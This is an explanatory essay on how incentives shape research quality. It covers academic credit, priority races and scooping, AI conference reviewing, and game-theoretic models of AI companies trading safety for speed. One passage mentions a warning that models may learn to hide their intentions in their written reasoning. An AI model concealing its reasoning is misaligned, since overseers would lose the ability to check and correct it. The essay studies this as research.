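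In AI, reviewers decide which papers count, and their own habits may change too. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the selection argument with Holmstrom and Milgrom's principle in a model of AI conferences. In the model, authors can write papers to please reviewers, or do exploratory work whose value is harder to recognise. Reviewers can check a paper carefully or rely on superficial signs of merit. People or AI tools can do any of these things.

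The numbers that Liu and colleagues chose are illustrative. Acceptance is worth 1 to an author, a paper designed to please costs 0.1 to produce, and an exploratory paper costs 0.2. Careful reviewers accept 45% of the papers designed to please and 65% of the exploratory ones. Superficial reviewers do the opposite. The author's expected gain is the chance of acceptance minus the cost:

| | If all reviewers are careful | If all reviewers are superficial |
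|---|---|---|
| Paper designed to please | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Exploratory paper | 0.45 | 0.25 |

When all reviewers are careful, authors do better with exploratory work than with papers designed to please, but this advantage disappears once a quarter of reviews are superficial. Papers designed to please add to reviewers' workload, and when more than half of authors write them, reviewers do better by reviewing superficially. The field therefore settles into either exploratory work with careful reviews or papers designed to please with superficial ones, and an author or reviewer who changes alone does worse.

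Conferences accept 65% of papers in both outcomes, so the difference would not show up in their statistics. If an accepted paper designed to please has 0.6 of the scientific value of an exploratory one, the total value of accepted papers falls by 40%. This loss depends entirely on the assumed value of 0.6. When Liu and colleagues set it to 1.2 instead, the supposedly bad outcome was better.

Their most worrying result for AI is that if authors can produce two papers designed to please in the time that one exploratory paper takes, the good outcome is no longer stable, even if every reviewer starts out careful. AI writing tools could have this effect.

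Liu and colleagues do not show that any conference is in this trap, but they cite evidence that superficial reviewing is easy to fool. In one adversarial test, AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers reporting experiments that never took place. In another study, auditors looking for hidden flaws in AI-generated research were right 54% of the time with only the manuscript, and 82% of the time when they could also see records of the work, such as the code.

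The model is partly about which problems researchers choose. A paper designed to please may be correct but answer a dull question, or it may be wrong. Liu and colleagues use a single number for a paper's value, so the model cannot distinguish a field that has become timid from one that has become careless.

### What researchers report

Heuritsch (2021), in *Reflexive Behaviour*, asked astronomers around the world how much pressure to publish they felt and how often they saw 18 kinds of misbehaviour in their field, from fabricating data to neglecting students. She received 3,509 responses, of which 2,011 were complete. Differences in pressure accounted for about 10% of the variation in how much misbehaviour they reported.

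This link is modest and may not be causal. Astronomers reported what they had seen others do, so the survey does not show that those under pressure behaved worse themselves. Some questions in the pressure scale asked about the harm that pressure does to science, and people who believe in that harm are likely to report more misbehaviour too. People with grievances may also have been more willing to finish a survey that took up to an hour. The 10% figure comes from only 520 respondents, because the analysis left out anyone who had skipped a question or had not recently applied for both a grant and telescope time.

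Heuritsch also ranked kinds of misbehaviour by multiplying how often astronomers saw each one by how much damage they thought it did. The top two concerned problem choice. Choosing a research question only because it is fashionable ranked first, and avoiding an important question because it is unfashionable ranked second. Biased interpretation of data, a failure of care, ranked third. Astronomers considered fabrication very damaging but rare.

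Complaints about counting publications are also common in fields closer to AI. *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem* cites a survey of 280 software-engineering researchers. More than half said some aspect of publishing was not working well, and a preference for quantity over quality was among their main complaints. These answers show that researchers dislike the system, but not that it makes their results less reliable.

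Inventors' behaviour may be better evidence than researchers' opinions. *How bad is publish-or-perish for the quality of science?*, an essay on the economics of research, describes a 2018 study by Bikard of 39 discoveries that university and company scientists had made independently. Patents were 23% less likely to cite the university paper than the company paper on the same discovery. In interviews, inventors said they trusted company research more because a drug eventually has to work, whereas academics only have to get a paper into a good journal. This is evidence about academic research's reputation, which may be undeserved.

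### Are researchers really publishing more?

The main objection to this view is that publication lists may have grown because researchers co-author more, not because each one produces more. Suppose four researchers each write one paper a year on their own. If they start helping one another and put all four names on every paper, each can list four papers a year without working faster or checking less, although the group still produces only four in total.

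Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, tested whether this explains the trend. He used the publication records of early-career researchers at Western institutions in five broad fields: chemistry and materials, earth and environmental sciences, engineering, health sciences, and life sciences. The main analysis covers 90,735 people, and his largest check covers more than 200,000. He divided the credit for each paper among its authors, giving the first author the largest share and the last author the next largest, then added up each person's shares over their first ten years of publishing.

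Researchers who started in the early 2010s published 22% to 46% more papers per person than those who started in the late 1990s, depending on the field, and their papers had 39% to 62% more authors. Output adjusted for co-authorship hardly changed in most fields. It fell by 9% in the life sciences and rose by 8% in chemistry and materials, but that rise disappeared when Leibel varied his methods.

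Longer publication lists, such as those of the French biologists, therefore do not show that researchers are slicing their work more thinly or taking less care over each paper. The lack of a rise in adjusted output also counts against the idea that methods have been getting steadily worse. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, a laboratory that falls from the starting level of effort to the minimum publishes almost nine times as many new findings, so a long decline in care should have raised adjusted output. Such a decline might still have gone unnoticed if papers now take more work for other reasons, and Leibel cites evidence that life-science papers contain more figures and supplementary material than they used to.

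Smaldino and McElreath's own data also show no trend in statistical power. In the 44 reviews they collected from the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011, the average study had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect. These figures suggest that methods have been weak for a long time rather than declining.

Leibel's finding does not refute the claim that careless groups have an advantage. He compared generations, but selection acts on differences between groups working at the same time. If careful groups publish less than careless ones and lose jobs as a result, the average can still stay flat for decades. Hiring committees also tend to count whole papers rather than each author's share. Smaldino and McElreath suggested that collaboration may be a response to this counting, since contributing a little to many projects produces a longer publication list than contributing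 a lot to a few. In that case, rewarding publication counts has changed how people work, though not necessarily how well they check their work.

Computer science is not one of Leibel's five fields, but *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the field's papers from 2010 to 2025. Growth in the number of authors explained nearly all the growth in AI preprints and ICLR submissions, while papers per author, adjusted for co-authorship, stayed almost constant. Teams have grown in computer science too, from an average of 2.6 authors per paper in 2000 to 4.6 in 2024, according to *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025).

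The average stayed steady because many newcomers publish little, which offset the gains of researchers who published in both 2021 and 2025 and increased their adjusted output. Li and colleagues found that gaps in output widened even between researchers who had once published about the same amount. This matters for the selection argument because, if hiring committees count papers, those who pulled ahead will train more of the next generation. Li and colleagues did not measure the quality of the papers, so it is unclear whether these researchers check their work less than the people they overtook or have better tools and more help.

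## The defence of competition for credit

Rewarding scientists with credit leads to haste and weak methods, but defenders of competition think the benefits outweigh these harms. Credit gets scientists to work hard and publish, and it can also spread them over several approaches to a problem. This last benefit is the least obvious, and philosophers have worked it out in detail.

### Spreading researchers over several approaches

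In the 1920s and 1930s, most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, because calculations seemed to show that moving a continent would take an impossibly large force. A few, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that geology was better off for having them, even if they were unreasonable on the evidence of the time. If all scientists followed the evidence, they would all choose the approach that looked best, and nobody would be working on an alternative if that approach failed.

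Kitcher imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study it with X-rays or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising. With n chemists working on it, a method succeeds with probability

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed.

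Suppose there are 20 chemists, p is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for models, and k is 0.2 (these numbers are invented). Whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it.

| How the chemists choose | Using X-rays | Building models | Chance that someone finds the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pick the more promising method | 20 | 0 | 58.9% |
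| Each tries to win the prize | 15 | 5 | 76.0% |
| A planner assigns them | 12 | 8 | 78.5% |

When all 20 use X-rays, each has a 2.9% chance of the prize. A chemist who switches to models has a 5.4% chance, because no one else is using them. Others follow her until five have switched, at which point each chemist has about a 3.8% chance with either method. Ambitious chemists therefore do nearly as well as a planner could, and much better than chemists who care only about using the best method.

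This can fail when progress on a method is slow at first and speeds up as people join, a case Kitcher also considers. If each method needs six people to reach its full potential, a chemist who switches alone has a 2.2% chance of the prize, compared with 3% if she stays. So nobody switches, and the field has a 60% chance of success when it could have had 90%. Two chemists who switched together would each have a 3.9% chance, and others would then follow. Kitcher concludes that laboratory heads can help by taking their students with them when they switch. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, likewise argues that a good spread of researchers depends partly on institutions, not just on individuals pursuing their own interests.

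### Why only the first success counts

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains why credit should go to whoever makes a discovery first. Society usually gains little when a second team makes the same discovery, and the priority rule discourages scientists from spending their time repeating it.

For example, suppose one team has an 80% chance of solving a problem. A second team could work on the same problem with the same chance of success, or on an equally important one that it has a 50% chance of solving. If every success earned full credit, the second team would choose the first problem. But its work there would matter only if it succeeded and the other team failed, which has a 16% chance of happening. Under the priority rule, the second team would get credit in that case and could expect to win half of the races in which both teams succeed. Its total chance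 of credit would be 48%, so it would choose the other problem.

The rule is only a rough guide. If the second team's chance on the other problem were 40%, it would still join the crowded problem, even though its work there would be worth less than half as much to society. A scientist who enters a race gains partly by taking credit that someone else would have earned.

### How many people a big problem attracts

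Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, model the decision to enter such a race. Each scientist has some "scientific capital", h, which covers ability, money and staff. The problem has a difficulty, d, and at any moment a scientist solves it at a rate of h/d. The first to solve it receives a prize, V. Entering costs a fixed amount, F, and scientists also give up ordinary work worth x per unit of capital per unit of time. If everyone in the race has a total capital of H, a scientist can expect to gain

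(V − xd) × h/H − F

The fraction h/H is her chance of winning. In the paper's example, three scholars consider deciphering some ancient symbols. Alice has a capital of 10, Bob 5 and Carol 4. The prize is 20, the difficulty 5, the cost of lost work 1 and the entry cost 4. If Alice and Bob enter, Bob can expect to gain 1. Carol would expect to lose 0.84 if she joined, so she stays out. In general, scientists in the model enter in order of capital, highest first, until the next one would expect to lose by entering.

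What society gains from another entrant is an earlier solution. Let B be the value of the solution to society on the day it arrives, and r the rate at which society discounts later benefits. If society's costs are the same as the scientists', another entrant is worth having when

(B − xd) × [H/(H + dr) − H₀/(H₀ + dr)] > F

where H₀ is the total capital without the entrant and H the total with the entrant. Bergstrom and colleagues do not apply this condition to the three scholars, but it is easy to do so with a discount rate of 0.5, which they use elsewhere.

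| Value of the solution to society (B) | Who should enter | Alice and Bob are |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 75 | Alice | Too many |
| 75 to about 155 | Alice and Bob | The right number |
| Above about 155 | All three | Too few |

A one-in-three chance of the prize is enough to attract Bob. But his joining shortens the expected wait for a solution only from 0.50 to 0.33 units of time, so his effort is justified only if the solution is valuable enough. Credit attracts too many people to a problem when scientists value it more than society should. It attracts too few when it greatly understates what a solution would be worth to society.

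### Sharing results along the way

Competition can also make scientists share unfinished work. Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, proves in a game-theoretic model that the desire for credit can be enough to make scientists share their results, even if nobody enforces a norm of sharing. Bergstrom and colleagues add that scientists are most likely to publish a partial result at once when it is valuable or was easy to get, or when they have strong rivals, because waiting would then put too much credit at risk.

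Bergstrom and colleagues also show that sharing results early can slow a field down. In their example, two microbiologists want to know how a bacterium spread from songbirds to ducks and geese. They must first sequence genomes and then work out the biochemistry, which earns less credit. If they can publish the first stage separately, the weaker scientist takes her credit and leaves the second stage to her rival. If only a complete solution earned credit, both would stay to the end. With the paper's numbers, the complete solution takes 2.44 units of time on average with early publication and 2.31 without. Bergstrom and colleagues also calculate that early publication leaves society worse off overall. Their own formula seems to show that it leaves society better off, because the weaker scientist's extra work on the second stage outweighs the time it saves.

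### What being scooped costs

All these models depend on how much more credit the winner gets. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured this with the protein archive they used to study quality. The archive keeps a new structure secret until its authors publish, for up to a year, so two teams can determine the same protein's structure without knowing about each other. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of structures.

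In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. The Irvine team still deposited its structure a week before the Leiden team and made it public two months before. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while the Leiden paper appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

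Luck seems to have decided most of these races. Winners were somewhat more likely to come from leading universities, but their structures were no better, and adjusting for differences between the teams hardly changed the results. Scooped teams were 2.6 percentage points less likely to publish than winners, who published 88% of the time. They were also 20% less likely to get into one of the field's top ten journals, and their papers received 21% fewer citations, or about 44% of the pair's combined total. Scooped papers had only about 4% fewer citations than winning papers in the same journal, so most of the citation loss came from the decisions of editors and reviewers rather than readers.

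Being scooped harmed early-career scientists more. Over the next five years, scooped scientists who had been publishing for seven years or less were 12% less likely to publish anything else in the life sciences, and their later work received 34% fewer citations. Almost all of the more experienced scientists kept publishing, and their later work received 16% fewer citations. Scooped scientists who kept publishing produced about as many papers as the winners.

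A team's reputation could matter more than publishing first. When a well-known team scooped a little-known one, it received 65% of their combined citations, but a little-known team that scooped a well-known one received 46%.

Some teams had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when they learned they had been scooped. Those that carried on took 1.4 years longer than teams scooped later in the process. They tended to add more proteins and write more about what the protein does, and they were more likely to use a technique that builds on an existing structure. This supports the defence of competition, because the losers used what the winners had published and went on to study something new. But the data don't include teams that gave up before depositing anything.

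### The feared penalty and the real one

Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project. The fairest comparison for their answers is with real races in which one team published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* and the losing team was scooped soon after depositing.

| | What scientists expected | Comparable races | All races |
|---|---|---|---|
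| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 8% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing if scooped | 67% | 98% | 85% |
| Loss of citations if scooped | 59% | 14% | 21% |

Scientists may have been thinking of broader kinds of overlap than two teams solving the same protein, which would explain part of the difference in the first row. Only 9% of those invited replied, and those most worried about being scooped may have been more likely to reply. Even so, the gap in expected citations is very large.

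Scientists decide how long to work before they know whether they will be scooped, so they can act only on the penalty they expect. In the earlier model of maturation time, with its invented numbers and an 80% chance of a rival, a scientist who expects to lose 21% of the credit by coming second works for 1.51 years and reaches a quality of 0.78. One who expects to lose 59% stops after 0.87 years, at a quality of 0.58. If real scientists behave like this, much of the damage from racing comes from overestimating the penalty. Hill and Stein hope that the true figures will reassure people, but did not test whether this happens.

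Some of the fear is reasonable, though, because a doctoral student has more to lose than the average scientist. The penalty also grows with delay, from no lost citations for papers that came out within a month of the winner's to half for those about eight months behind. A scientist who thinks a rival is close therefore has a reason to hurry even if she knows the average penalty.

A smaller penalty for finishing second need not remove the benefits that Kitcher and Strevens describe. Kitcher's chemists would divide between methods in the same way if everyone using the successful method shared the prize equally. In the example of two teams that each have an 80% chance, the second team's expected credit would still be 48% if the teams split the credit whenever both succeeded. But scientists would lose a reason to publish quickly. As Dasgupta and David pointed out, splitting credit also raises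 the problem that a team that publishes second cannot easily prove it would have succeeded without reading the first paper.

### Open and closed AI safety research

Credit is a weaker incentive for AI companies. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay by a participant in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, argues that companies may practise "safety hoarding", holding back important safety research for commercial reasons. A company might want customers to see it as the only safe choice, or to be ready for stricter laws before its competitors are. It might also hide a method that works but costs too much to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why its own products lack it.

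If companies keep their safety research to themselves, competitors may release models without protections that already exist. Several teams may do the same work, and outside researchers have to guess which problems the companies have already studied. Publication can have the opposite effect. OpenAI published a warning that models may learn to hide their intentions in the reasoning they write out before answering, and researchers from several organisations soon issued a joint warning.

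The evidence of hoarding is mostly anecdotal. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said it published most of its work relevant to existential risk. But Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance to publishing on that subject. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers at Anthropic told the essay's author they were generally free to publish but had to weigh whether it was worth the effort.

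These accounts show that companies keep some safety research to themselves, but the reasons are much less clear. The essay suggests that lack of time and other ordinary causes probably explain most of it. There is better evidence of a commercial motive in the self-driving car industry. In a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, people working in that industry described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and said this made their companies reluctant to share crash data.

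Secrecy is sometimes the safer choice. A paper explaining how to get past a released model's safeguards would help people who want to misuse the model. Some safety methods also make models more useful, which speeds up the development of more capable ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a way to make models follow human wishes and later made commercial chatbots possible. Quick publication is easiest to justify for methods that make models safer without helping anyone build more powerful ones, but researchers often cannot tell in advance which methods those are.

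### When people rely on a mistake

Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. When he extends his argument from methods to theories, he also assumes a theory that overcomes all its known problems must be true, which he calls "very optimistic". Safety methods seldom meet this standard, because a safeguard can pass every test its inventors thought of and still fail against an attack they did not foresee.

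When a correct answer is hard to recognise, a second team's success is worth more than Strevens's argument implies. The Leiden team's structure was essentially identical to the Irvine team's, which gave other biologists a reason to trust both. If each team has a 20% chance of being wrong, and two wrong answers would agree one time in ten, a single result is 80% likely to be right and two matching results are more than 99% likely to be right. The priority rule gives the second team less credit even though its result provides much of this confidence.

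Early publication also becomes riskier. For example, the inventors of a safeguard with an 80% chance of working might either publish now or spend three months on checks that would catch three-quarters of possible failures. If companies adopt the safeguard as soon as it appears, publishing now brings an average of 2.4 extra months of real protection, but it also creates a 15% chance that companies rely on a faulty safeguard that the checks would have caught. If a month of false confidence does as much harm as a month of real protection does good, publishing now is better if someone exposes the fault within 16 months on average. If false confidence does four times as much harm, that limit falls to four months.

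Better versions of hurried protein structures took about three years to appear, which would be far too slow in this example. Publication might bring faster corrections in AI, because other researchers can often test a method without having to grow a crystal. But they need a reason to spend time on it, and a paper showing that someone else's method fails can be hard to publish. Companies could protect themselves by waiting for a replication before they adopt a method, though they would lose some of the speed that competition is supposed to provide. Secrecy does not remove the danger either, since a company can rely on its own faulty safeguard, and only its staff and the outsiders it lets in can check the research behind it.

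## The view that competition between AI companies is the main cause

A company that doubts one of its safeguards can postpone a release, but that costs money. Some people think this cost determines how much safety work gets done, and that academic credit hardly matters. Companies own the computers that train the most capable models, and they choose the release dates. If managers cut six weeks of testing to three, it makes little difference how careful the testers are.

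*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists what a company can gain by moving first: market share, the best staff and data, and the chance to set industry standards. Each company therefore spends less on safety than it would like. Its rivals do the same, so all the companies end up in roughly the same competitive positions as before, but with less safety.

Some company leaders describe their situation this way. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take these answers as a sign that each company would slow down only if the others did. But leaders can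 give such answers without committing to anything, and the answers put the blame on rivals.

The case for this view rests largely on mathematical models. They leave out academic credit, so they can show that competition between companies would be enough to reduce safety, but not that it matters more than credit does.

### From patent races to release races

Economists were studying races between companies long before AI companies existed. In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, several identical firms compete for a patent worth V. Each spends an amount x on research at the start, which buys it a chance of h(x) per unit of time of finishing. Its expected profit is

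V × h(x) / (a + r + h(x)) − x

Here r is the discount rate, and a is the combined rate at which the firm's rivals are likely to finish. The rivals matter to the firm only because they may finish first. Loury found that if each extra dollar spent adds less speed than the one before, expected profit stays above zero however many firms are competing. Another firm can therefore always expect to gain something by joining.

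Models of AI races keep the prize and the pressure from rivals, and add a danger that all the competitors share. In Loury's race, a firm can lose at most its investment. A scientist who loses a priority race loses credit, and a hurried protein structure mostly wastes other biologists' time. But a sufficiently dangerous AI system could harm everyone, including its developer's competitors. A company that speeds up therefore bears only part of the risk it adds, and one that holds back is still exposed to the risks its rivals take.

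*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) compares competition between AI companies with the race for the atomic bomb. In 1942, physicists on the American project feared that a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction in the atmosphere or the oceans and end life on Earth. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run that risk. He later decided to go ahead as long as the odds were below about three in a million.

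The reward for winning is different too. Companies race for revenue, and an early lead may help them earn more later. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) give several reasons in *AI Safety and Competition*. Users' questions and corrections help a company improve its model, a better model helps its engineers build the next one, and customers who have organised their work around one product find it expensive to switch. But the runner-up can also be profitable, so a release race need not have a single winner.

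Scientists must publish to earn credit, but an AI company can sell access to a model while keeping its methods and test results private. Much of the defence of competition for credit therefore does not apply to races to release models. Companies may still spread out over different approaches, as Kitcher's chemists do, but they have less reason to show one another their mistakes.

### Trading safety for speed

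The best-known model of an AI race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report that became a journal article in 2016. In the model, n teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random from between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is

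c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' safety levels make no difference to the risk.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill matters more when μ is large, because dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so a weak team can rarely win by taking risks.

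Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, an enmity of 0.6, and full knowledge of each other (the numbers are invented). If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4. The weaker team can beat that only by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of just under 0.2. If it lets the stronger team win, its expected payoff is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.2, so it has no reason to cut safety that far.

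If the stronger team chose 0.6, its score would fall to 0.3. The weaker team could then win with a safety level of almost 0.3 and expect a payoff of almost 0.3. Losing would give it only 0.24, so it would overtake. The stronger team therefore chooses 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%, even though the stronger team wins and both teams want to avoid a disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

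Teams choose differently when they know less. If each team knows only its own capability, Armstrong and colleagues show that it chooses

s = c / (en − e + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. If no team knows even its own capability, all of them choose the same level. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. The same cut costs it ε/n, because it wins one time in n and is then more likely to cause a disaster. These balance when

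s = μ / (en)

The table applies all three rules with μ set to 1 and enmity to 0.6. The last two columns average over every capability the teams might have.

| What teams know | Leader's safety level in the example | Chance of disaster in the example | Average for two teams | Average for five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0.83 | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| Only their own | 0.56 | 44% | 58% | 75% |
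| Everyone's | 0.50 | 50% | 48% | 72% |

Halving enmity to 0.3 has a large effect, reducing the averages for two teams to 0%, 49% and 27%. Extra teams usually add danger, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that races were safest when teams didn't know where they stood. Such a team cannot tell whether cutting back on safety would win the race, and it would bear the extra risk even in races it was going to win anyway. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that rival groups should merge or build trust, and that researchers should favour technical approaches in which taking risks gains little time.

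### When it helps to know a rival's position

Learning a rival's capability can make a team more careful or less careful, a difference that averages don't show. In the example, a team with a capability of 0.9 that knows nothing about its rival chooses a safety level of 0.56. If the two teams then learn each other's capabilities and the rival's is 0.8, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.17. If the rival's is 0.3, the leader chooses complete safety. With these numbers, the leader becomes less careful if the gap is smaller than about 0.34 and more careful if it is larger.

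Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, examined how far this depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their version, luck also matters. If two competitors have scores of k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 2, and a 99% chance when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong's.

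Luck makes close races less dangerous, because cutting safety no longer guarantees a win. In Armstrong's model, two equally capable teams that know they are level take no precautions. In the later version, which adds luck, they choose a safety level of 2 / (m × enmity), up to a maximum of 1, which is complete safety. With an enmity of 0.6, the safety level is 0.33 when m is 10 and 1 when m is 3.

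Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are very decisive. In their main illustration, this happens once m, the measure of decisiveness, passes 6. They also confirm that a race in which nobody knows any competitor's capability is at least as safe as one in which each competitor knows only its own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote about governments, and their examples come from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and it hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 of them and had learned that the Soviet Union had four, so accurate information might have prevented the rush. Information had the opposite effect when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik. The launch showed that the two countries were close, and the United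 States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. They chose these cases to illustrate their model, not to test it. Also, a government may fear a rival more than a company fears a competitor.

AI companies publish test scores with their models, so each has some idea of how capable its rivals are, but they know less about whether a rival has slowed down. This matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where two firms develop a technology that grows more dangerous as it advances. While the danger is small compared with the profit from going further, each firm continues whatever the other does. Once the danger is large enough, each wants to stop, but only if the other stops too.

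If each firm can see at once when the other stops, either can stop first and rely on its rival to follow. If the news arrives very late, both may keep going until a disaster occurs. With somewhat faster news, they eventually stop, but each is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh also show that good information may not be enough if a firm suspects that its rival would never stop.

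### The number of companies

If competition makes companies take risks, having fewer companies might make AI safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies this with a model of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of coming first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

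When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a certain number of firms, the race becomes so dangerous that building AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that builds it, yet all the firms keep racing. Dziuda explains in an account by the authors' university (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a firm that drops out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

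When every firm has more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on risk depends on which side of this cutoff the market is on. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Limiting access to computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with few competitors. Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of firms and supporting those that remain.

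Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a government project that puts safety first can improve the outcome, partly because private firms become more cautious in response. A firm that can convincingly commit to going slowly may have a similar effect on its rivals. This offers another explanation for why company leaders call for regulation while investing billions in AI, since rules that bind everyone would relieve each firm of pressure from the others.

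The result about the number of firms depends on how the race works. In Polborn's earlier model, the most dangerous number of competitors is usually two. Each player chooses how few restrictions to place on its technology, and the least restricted version determines the risk for everyone. Removing restrictions improves a player's chance of winning, but a small improvement is less likely to change who wins when there are more players. The incentive to remove restrictions is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players, so it falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.16 with five. Two is the worst number only if every player fears a catastrophe more than it values winning. The model doesn't include the fixed pool of resources that drives the 2026 result.

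### Separating the reasons for speed

Companies in a race may hurry because they want their money sooner, because others bear most of the risk they create, or because they want to beat their rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these three reasons and quantifies each.

Gan's model covers the period between AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Three companies each choose how much of their computing power to use for making models more capable, while a fixed 5% goes to safety and the rest to serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, and a year's work reduces the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Going slowly therefore reduces the risk at each stage, but it also means more time with dangerous systems.

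The comparison depends on what Gan calls a hurdle, the reduction in danger that would persuade a company to delay another month. For three racing companies, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month, made up as follows.

- Discounting accounts for 0.25%, because money that arrives a month later is worth slightly less.
- The shared hazard adds 0.50%. Each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, so it demands three times as large a reduction before it will wait.
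- The contest for commercial leadership adds 7.5%. A company with a year's lead over two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all are level.

In symbols, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, r the monthly discount rate, κ the value of a head start in the contest, and π the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize. The second term has the same role as the fear of being scooped in Hill and Stein's model of when scientists publish. Under a common rule that sets the same pace for everyone, nobody can gain a lead and the industry counts the whole danger, so the hurdle is only r.

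| | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger from its own speed | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for arriving early | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the risk that the contest explains depends on whether it is removed before or after the companies count all the danger they create. Removing it first eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk between racing and the common rule, or 91%. If the companies already count all the danger, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two is 65%. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects. A company that counts only a third of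 the danger gives three times as much weight to every private reason for speed, including the prize.

These figures rest on assumptions rather than measurements of real companies. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability. Discounting and the shared hazard could not explain such a high share, so Gan set the strength of the contest to account for the rest. The 7.5% is therefore what the contest would have to contribute if the other assumptions were right. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%, and the shared hazard becomes the larger cause.

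In this model too, the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of companies, from 53% with two to 81% with four. Gan is less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about one company setting an example. If one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their spending on capability only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

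If every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, companies would publish late or hold some findings back, which would restore part of the race, and foreign rivals could use what they published.

### Does safety always cost speed?

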